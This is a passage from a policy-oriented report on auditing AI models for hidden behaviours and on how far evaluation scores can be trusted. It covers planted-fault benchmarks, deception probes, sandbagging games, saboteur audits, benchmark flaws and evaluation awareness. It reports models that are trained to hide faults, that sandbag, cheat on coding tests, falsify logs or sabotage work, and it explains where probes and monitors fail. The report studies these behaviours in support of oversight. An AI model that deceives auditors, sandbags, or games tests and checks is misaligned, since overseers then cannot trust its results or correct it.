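Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose weights are public, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include giving only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, leaning towards Russia's interests when discussing policy, and inventing citations on AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with example conversations displaying it. They also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger version of that training, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

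The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

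The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. It could find some behaviours, such as flattery, which show up in ordinary conversation.

The best tools also needed no access to the model's internals. One has the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, where it may produce information that it would not give as an assistant. This tool did no better than chat when the agent wrote the texts itself, but success rose to 58.0% when a second language model supplied up to 100 varied texts at a time. Two other black-box tools, one that has the model write the user's next message and one that supplies the opening words of the model's reply, improved in the same way, to 53.2% and 51.6%.

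The internal tools included sparse autoencoders and steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the auditor adds to the model's activations while the model writes a reply. Researchers calculate it by subtracting the activations in one situation from those in another, for instance those during a dishonest answer from those during an honest one. The auditor compares the altered reply with the model's normal reply to the same question, and has to decide whether the difference reveals something about the model or is a side effect of disturbing it.

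An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. For example, it might describe the activations at one point in a reply as "doubts about a new law". Its output is the easiest to read of any of the tools, but a fluent description can be false, so the auditor has to judge whether it is true.

Honesty steering cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The altered replies often contained admissions of faults the model did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles and a different steering vector were the best internal tools, and each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

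Whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table averages the five internal tools and compares them with chat alone:

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training not to confess | Change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | About zero |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
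| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The assisted black-box tools had a similar weakness, since most of their gains came on the models trained with documents. On those models, continuing raw text found the behaviour more than 80% of the time. On the hardest models, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

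AuditBench also defines success generously, since an agent that submits nine false accusations and one true one counts as having found the fault. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would accuse a sound one. The researchers adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have raised the scores a little. They also found a fault they had not planted in the first batch of models. An error in the training data had taught many of the models with the stronger training to write the user's side of the conversation as well as their own. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

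### Evidence that the agent could not use

Poor tools explain only some of the failures. Sheshadri and colleagues checked separately whether a tool's output contained a useful clue, and found that agents often missed the behaviour even when they had the clue.

In one planted behaviour, the model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the known test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to the fault. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. They did not give the model an impossible problem and check its answer, which would have exposed the cheating.

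The same kind of tool helped with another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. The features the tool showed concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two assisted black-box tools. For the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped. The best method was to have the model write messages as the user. Many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed that up.

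Agents also neglected tools that worked. They never used plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A stronger agent or an experienced person might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. For now, if a company states that its auditors "had access to interpretability tools", regulators learn little about what the auditors found with them.

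### Probes for deceptive answers

A linear probe is the simplest internal tool. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. To make one for deception, researchers collect activations from answers they know to be honest or deceptive and choose the weights that best separate the two groups. The auditor receives a score for each word or answer and has to infer that a high score means deception, rather than some feature of style or subject that happened to occur alongside deception in the training examples.

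A 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research prompted much of this work. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained several deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them in situations unlike the training examples, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. The best probes were ordinary logistic regressions. When set to flag 1% of conversations unrelated to deception, the probes caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still judged this too weak to be a robust defence. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) later rebuilt the probe on the same model and reproduced the results.

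Deception may be much rarer than 1% of answers, in which case most alarms from a probe with a 1% false-positive rate would be false. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and 1,000 of them are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of those finds 950, but it also flags 9,990 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 12 is correct. That might be acceptable if a person or a slower program reviews the alarms, but an alarm alone would be poor grounds for a finding against a company.

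Later tests were less favourable. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents doing tasks under pressure, including some in which the agent had falsified information. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, which means it would rank a random falsified run above a random clean one about 98% of the time. It caught 56.8% of the falsified runs when the alarm was set to a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. A developer could truthfully publish the AUROC alone, and a regulator could not tell from it how many falsified runs the probe would miss at these settings.

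The agents that falsified things in *AgentDecept* ran on Google's Gemini, but the researchers replayed the records through a smaller public model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's internals instead. An auditor could do this without access to Gemini's weights. However, the result shows only that falsification in a record can be detected from the internals of another model reading it, not that a probe can detect an intention to deceive in the model that wrote it.

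Changes in writing style can also make a probe less accurate. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that near-perfect scores on clean data collapsed when the style changed. Training the probes on varied styles restored almost all of the accuracy, even on styles absent from the training data. Accuracy also depends on the model. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found that their probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% on models with more than 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions of those larger models trained to reason. Both papers conclude that deception does not correspond to a single direction in a model's activations, so a probe can work well for one sort of lie and miss another.

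One clear advantage of probes is that they need little computation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes a probe for detecting conversations with serious real-world consequences. It rivalled monitors built from whole language models while using up to a million times less computation. A company could run such a probe on every conversation, and an auditor could ask for the record of its alarms.

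### A game with innocent models

AuditBench does not cover the risk that auditors will accuse a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that does. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic gave a team of auditors five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, which let the researchers prove that the models had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them had odd but harmless habits.

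The auditors had 160 person-hours, the models' weights, and a weaker model they knew to be sound for comparison. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the sound models was sandbagging, and the model they called "the only model that should be deployed" was in fact sandbagging. One of the sound models they misclassified was the comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. They expected this larger model to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. Their stated confidence may exaggerate what they believed, because the scoring rules rewarded high figures.

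Deception probes did better than the auditors' other methods. Across many tests, they gave clearly higher scores to the sandbagging model that the auditors recommended. But the red team had designed its models to mislead detectors, and the probes also gave false alarms on harmless habits of speech. The auditors could not tell which probe results to trust, so they mostly ignored the probes and relied on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Taylor and colleagues conclude that trusting the probes would have made the auditors' predictions somewhat better.

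In a second round of 80 person-hours, the auditors could train the models further. They trained each model repeatedly on one correct answer to a test question, written by a stronger model. A single example should do little for a model that lacks an ability, but it may bring out an ability the model is hiding. This training exposed the sandbagger they had recommended and cleared one innocent model. They ran out of time to try it on the tests where the other sandbagger was underperforming, and they had also become less suspicious of that model, so they judged two of the five models correctly. Later checks showed that the training would have restored the hidden ability in both sandbaggers.

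The method can also raise false alarms. One model with no planted fault gained ten points on a difficult science test after the training, which kept the auditors suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using the training to remove possible sandbagging, rather than to detect it, before measuring a dangerous ability, because a false alarm matters little there. They add that a password-based fault may be easier to undo than one that arose on its own.

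### Audit reports written from internal evidence

Even good internal evidence must be written up in a report that an official can rely on. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how a language model uses such evidence when it writes the report. The model had to interpret 60 passages from AI laws and policies and support each finding with evidence. For each passage, Yoo kept the instructions and the model the same and changed only the evidence supplied. There were ten versions of the evidence, which produced 600 reports.

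In one version the evidence came from the passage itself, as selected sentences and notes. In another it came from the internals of a second model that had read the passage, and included sparse autoencoder labels and steering results. A third version combined the two. A fourth supplied internal evidence from a different passage without telling the report-writing model. Human reviewers scored the 240 reports from these four versions on a scale from 1 to 5:

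| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports based on internal evidence were about as correct as the others but much less firmly tied to the text. They also cited about ten items of evidence each instead of four. Reports based on the wrong passage's evidence cited almost as many, so the number of citations is not a reliable sign of thoroughness.

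Of the 60 reports with evidence from the wrong passage, 39 still scored at least 4 for correctness even though the report-writing model badly misused the evidence. The model could read the law well enough to answer correctly, but it supported its answers with irrelevant labels. In one case it gave a partly correct account of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and cited material about transparency from another passage. The model warned that its evidence was weak in only three of the 39 reports. An official who checked only the conclusions would have passed most of them.

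The study has a single author and used small models, a 7-billion-parameter report writer and a 2-billion-parameter model under inspection. A more capable report-writing model might detect that its evidence was irrelevant. The study also tested the reading of policy texts, which contain the answer. An audit of a chatbot's hidden behaviour has no such text to consult, so wrong evidence would probably distort the conclusion more. Yoo did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. The most useful part for a regulator is the method, which anyone can apply by swapping in evidence from another case and checking whether the report's confidence drops.

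### Audits before real releases

Anthropic has described its own pre-release audits in more detail than most developers. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its researchers looked for hidden goals, sycophancy and other unwanted tendencies. According to Anthropic, the agent with interpretability tools found some notable behaviours in real models. The findings in the Claude 4 system card, however, came from a different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and does not use interpretability tools. One finding was that the model tended to drift into blissful spiritual language. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, a post from December 2025, reports that methods from the Marks game informed later audits of released models.

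The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave interpretability a larger role. Researchers suppressed internal signs that the model was treating a scenario as a test, and in some cases it then behaved worse. Anthropic released the model, although some of its good behavioural scores evidently depended on its recognising the tests, which is a reason to read those scores more cautiously.

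In January 2026 Anthropic tested its audit process on planted faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting files, and added two harmless versions. Sam Bowman, who also does real audits, was the auditor. He had reports from an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and he correctly identified all five within two hours.

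On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. A regulator who receives only the average scores should also ask for the worst transcripts.

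The procedure tested only the models' behaviour, so its results are not evidence for tools that examine a model's internals. The test was also easy, as the paper's title indicates, because the researchers did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. However, the harmless versions behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out than they would be among normal models.

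### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Regulators are worried about faults that nobody planted, such as a hidden objective that might develop by accident over months of training. Results from planted faults may provide little evidence about the chance of finding such an objective.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than faults that arise on their own. Researchers usually add them in a short burst of training at the end, which leaves traces. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared a public copy of the Marks model with the model it was made from and listed the words that the copy had become more likely to use. The list pointed to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs, even though the copy had been trained to hide them. An auditor of a real chatbot may have no fault-free earlier version to compare it with. Auditors in these tests also know that there is a fault to find, and in AuditBench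 each fault can be described in one sentence.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than faults that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided by itself to underperform might have to plan this in its chain of thought, where an auditor could read it. But such a model might also adapt to the auditor's methods, which the planted version cannot do. Taylor and colleagues do not claim to know which effect is larger.

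AuditBench tested the same 14 behaviours under each type of training, but the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type and 22.2% for the hardest. If a regulator starts from a 10% chance of a hidden objective and the auditor never raises false alarms, an audit that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 5% at the 51.3% success rate, but only to about 8% at the 22.2% rate. The regulator does not know which type of training the real model resembles, or whether the model is harder to audit than either.

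A success rate from a test audit is a poor estimate of the success rate on real models. Test audits are more useful for showing that a method fails. Honesty steering led agents to pursue faults that did not exist, and there is little reason to expect it to be more reliable on a real model, where the faults are not known in advance. Test audits can also compare tools, provided that the result holds for more than one type of training. In AuditBench, the advantage of internal tools did not hold across types of training.

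### The case for relying on internal evidence now

Supporters of internal evidence point out that behavioural tests cannot prove the absence of a hidden objective. They argue that if regulators wait until the tools are mature, developers will have little reason to build the secure access and hire the staff that auditors need. Probes take little compute, and in the sandbagging game they gave a correct warning when the auditors' other methods did not. Regulators could ask for such evidence now and treat it as a reason to investigate further, which requires much less certainty than proof.

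Seth and Sankarapu said they would change their minds if internal evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests. AuditBench provides partial evidence of this. Its best black-box tools beat every internal one, and a regulator who had required internal evidence instead of varied prompting would have found fewer faults. The evidence is only partial because AuditBench contains no safe models and its auditor was a small agent.

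There is also no agreed way to check the evidence. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets out eight requirements for such audits and says that current methods fail two of them. They cannot automatically find the parts of a large model responsible for a behaviour, or translate what they find into terms a doctor or bank supervisor would use while stating how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. Lan and colleagues list checks that would help in the meantime. An auditor can run the same method on a model with random weights, where it should find nothing. A high probe score alone shows only a correlation, so the auditor can then alter the activations the probe reads and see whether the behaviour changes. Lan and colleagues warn against treating any such list as a certificate of correctness.

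A company that chooses what to submit could try several probes and report only the reassuring one, much as the bank can choose its own explanation method. Officials would find this hard to detect without their own access to the model, so for now it makes more sense to require access than to require companies to submit findings. A regulator could ask for the weights under secure conditions. It could also refuse to count any result from examining a model's internals in the model's favour unless the developer had shown how the same method performed on models with planted faults and on models without faults.

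Auditors can also use a model's weights for more than reading its activations. In the sandbagging game, further training worked best, and it requires the weights or an interface that can alter them. In the Marks game, the successful teams relied heavily on the training data. Both methods give an auditor something to check without trusting a label that another program has attached to a model's activations, and both have a better record so far than the internal tools. European officials can already ask for the weights of general-purpose models. On this evidence, they should also ask for samples of the training data.

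## Whether evaluation scores measure and predict behaviour

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they can check whether auditors find it. Most evaluation scores can't be checked this way, because there is no known fact about the model to compare them with. A chatbot that scores 80% on a reasoning test may reason well, or it may have seen the questions during training, and the score alone doesn't show which. Researchers have therefore begun to evaluate the tests as well as the models.

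### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. It has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the quality it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as anxiety directly and have to infer it from something like a questionnaire.

GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, is supposed to measure multi-step reasoning. The model answers school-level word problems, and a program marks an answer correct if it exactly matches the stored one. The score can mislead because a model may remember a problem instead of working it out, or may reason correctly but lose the mark for writing "12.0" when the stored answer is "12".

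In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the creators of such benchmarks had justified them. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model narrowed them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its creators drew.

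Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Most (78.2%) defined the quality being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, a common problem with qualities such as harmlessness. Only 16.0% used margins of error or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of these papers can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

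Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from easily available datasets. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of using convenient items with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score on them would not predict its performance with larger numbers.

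These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, and many of the tests in system cards are newer or private. A benchmark may also be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. Regulators can still use the review to ask any developer who reports a "harmlessness" score how it defined the word, where the test items came from, and whether models that score well on them also behave better elsewhere.

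### An audit of one benchmark

Even careful checking by experts can leave many faults in a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, and it succeeds if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed those with faults.

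Two years later, OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not. One test required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

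The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems the audit examined, not to the other 362 in the benchmark. The audit chose problems that o3 failed, which would have selected for broken tests, because a problem with a broken test looks just like a very hard one. It found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, compared with the best published score at the time of 80.9%.

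OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench problems that should have been nearly impossible, and in one case its chain of thought included information about a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to test what GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce from the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. Such earlier exposure to a benchmark, which researchers call contamination, raises scores, while faulty tests lower them. A regulator therefore cannot correct a SWE-bench score by assuming that it is always too high or always too low.

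OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to the website NeuronFeed, the company later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too.

Keeping test items secret would reduce contamination. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) recommends protecting the items still in use while publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them. It also notes that items are most informative when their difficulty is close to the limit of what current models can do, so someone has to keep paying experts to write harder ones. However, outsiders could not have found the faults in SWE-bench Verified without seeing the problems, so an independent body would need access to a secret test to check it.

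### One model, several scores

A sound set of test items can still produce very different scores for the same model. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

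Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

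METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A regulator who was given only the figure of 11.3 hours would not have known that METR doubted it. Nor would the regulator have known about the cheating, which might matter more to them than the time horizon.

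The software around a model can affect its score as much as the scoring rule does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. A program called a harness shows the model each position, passes the model's moves to the game and controls what the model can remember.

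In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long.

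The two headline scores also used different amounts of reasoning, with the lower score coming from the higher setting. A fair comparison changes only the harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning effort set to "none", the model did better in the second harness than at maximum effort in the first. Much of the press coverage ignored the difference between harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness. The Next Web had made that comparison itself. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

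Each of these figures helps to answer a different question:

| Result | What a regulator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sol, 11.3 hours (cheating counts as failure) | How long a task the model can complete within the rules |
| Sol, 71 hours (cheating attempts left out) | Very little, because several long tasks drop out |
| Sol, over 270 hours (cheating counts as success) | How far the model can satisfy an automatic scorer by any means |
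| Astra, 62.7% (standard harness) | How the model compares with other companies' models under the same conditions |
| Astra, 99.9% (OpenAI's features) | How well the model can do with software designed for it |

A regulator interested in the product that customers use should probably give more weight to Astra's second score, because OpenAI uses the same kinds of features in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and neither score shows how the model would behave if a user asked it to manage a company's accounts.

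A report of such a score should include the elicitation details and margin of error that STREAM recommends for weapons tests. It should also name the harness, the reasoning setting and the budget, and state how the scorer treated rule-breaking. If a reasonable change to one of these conditions would change the score substantially, the report should give both scores.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence

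OpenAI had already found that the harness affected Sol's score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with the same weights.

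This is an example of elicitation. If a regulator had required stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 30% on a test of some dangerous ability, changing two settings could have moved the model from below the threshold to above it.

Once evaluators have ruled out contamination and cheating, a high score shows that the model can do the tasks. A low score is less trustworthy because it may result from poor settings. SWE-bench and Sol's time horizon show why the checks for contamination and cheating are needed.

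The number of attempts matters when measuring ability, as it does when measuring harmful answers. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one correct answer, which they can use if they recognise it.

Developers also have more reason to look for missing ability on some tests than on others. OpenAI investigated Sol's puzzle score of 7.8% because it seemed too low for a model that could do advanced mathematics, and a higher score would be good publicity. A company has much less to gain from finding that a poor harness caused a low score on a biological weapons test. A regulator could ask whether the developer put as much effort into its dangerous-capability tests as into the benchmarks it advertises, and ask to see the settings for both.

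Elicitation cannot establish a model's maximum ability, because someone may later find a better method. A low score is best understood as the most that these testers could get from the model with this much effort. That is useful if the people a regulator is worried about have less skill and time than the testers.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Better elicitation does not help if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five yes-or-no questions that worked well on a small sample, then scored each transcript by the share of those questions on which the model's answer pointed to a test.

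Each model's AUROC measures how well it ranked test transcripts above real ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Scores across the 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and the newest model scored highest within each company's family. An earlier study by Joe Needham and colleagues, from 2025, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

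Small choices in method can also change these figures. Using a fixed set of questions lowered the measured awareness of some models by up to 0.08. Judging models from every company rated conversations written by Claude as more lifelike than others, so a different mix of real conversations could change the ranking. And a model that can recognise a test when asked may never check whether it is being tested unless prompted.

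Another method is to count how often a model writes in its chain of thought that it is being tested. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), tracked this through a stage of o3's training that rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check for misconduct such as deception, the share of answers in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had not included any alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

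o3's later results are harder to interpret. In one test that gives the model an incentive to falsify a log, the share of answers with reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% at a late stage of this training to 2.7% in the released model, while falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well or to stop writing such reasoning down, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. In a test of deliberate underperformance, both the reasoning and the misconduct increased. A low rate of such reasoning is therefore not good evidence that a model has stopped recognising tests.

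The model's internals give a third measure, which often differs from what the model writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained linear probes on six models with public weights. Each model's probe, at its best layer, separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no written sign of awareness, and the correlation between the probe's score and the written signs stayed below 0.19. The correlation could not have been very high, because so few answers showed any awareness. The models were also fairly small. Even so, a developer that reports only what its model wrote leaves out evidence that the model's internals might provide.

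Regulators most need to know whether awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic's suppression test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, suggests that it sometimes does. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic also reported that written awareness rose from 20% to 80% during that model's training, and several other groups have changed models' behaviour on safety tests by altering the same kind of internal signal.

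Other studies suggest that models can recognise a test without behaving very differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that wrote about being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

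An awareness rate alone therefore does not show how far a test score is wrong. A developer can estimate this better by running the same test twice, once normally and once with the internal signs of awareness suppressed, and publishing the difference. The developer would also need a control run with an unrelated change of similar size, to rule out side effects. Without such a comparison, it may be sensible to draw no conclusion. Heidari and colleagues mention that an outside evaluator declined to assess one of Anthropic's models because the model so often said it was being tested.

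### Forecasts checked against real traffic

A bank can check its credit model by seeing which borrowers default, although it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Chatbot developers can do something similar by forecasting how often a new model will misbehave, then comparing the forecast with the rate after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

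One way to forecast a new model's behaviour before release is to take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. Another language model, the grader, labels each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about having used a tool. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies.

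This approach largely avoids the problem of recognisable tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of those from OpenAI's ordinary evaluations. It often recognised the ordinary evaluations by their format, such as an exam-style question. Detection was much better than in *EvalDetectBench*, probably because these evaluations were easier to recognise.

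Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For hateful content, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 39, while the previous model's rate had been 18. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the live system, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

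Across the three models for which the paper gives forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. A harder test is to compare the forecasts with the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate overall.

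It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Regulators would most want to know about these changes, but nobody knows before release which categories they will occur in.

The simulation also made better predictions than OpenAI's usual evaluations, which use prompts that have caused problems in the past. For prohibited content whose real rate changed substantially, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the usual evaluations. In three of their six misses, the usual evaluations found no extremist content from either model, so both models got perfect scores and the evaluations could not detect the change.

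The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the results, which makes them more credible than forecasts made afterwards. However, they had improved the method after the model's release, and they later corrected errors in the data for the comparisons. One correction made the simulation look worse against the old model's rates.

### What the forecasts miss

The sample left out business customers, API and Codex use, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data. The evaluation also tested only one new reply at a time, so it could not show how a conversation might develop over the next ten messages. If a new model attracts different users or comes with new tools, earlier conversations may not contain the situations where it fails. Very rare failures are unlikely to appear in a sample of this size.

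Using the same grader before and after release can also hide the grader's errors. If it misses half of the lies about tool use, it will miss about half both times, and the forecast will look accurate. The comparison shows how well OpenAI can predict its grader's labels, but someone has to read a sample of the conversations to check whether those labels are right.

A fixed list of categories also cannot include a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. Williams and colleagues add an automated search for new kinds, and say it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. This is a single success, judged in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common. In another alignment blog post, OpenAI describes looking for unknown problems in conversations where the user's mood gets worse, which were about twice as likely to contain misbehaviour. This method would not catch a model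 that pleases its users while misleading them.

Simulation is harder when a model acts as an agent, because its next step may depend on files or websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work in Codex. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick out the real record did no better than guessing. This suggests the simulation is realistic, but does not establish that it accurately predicts behaviour.

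### What outsiders can do

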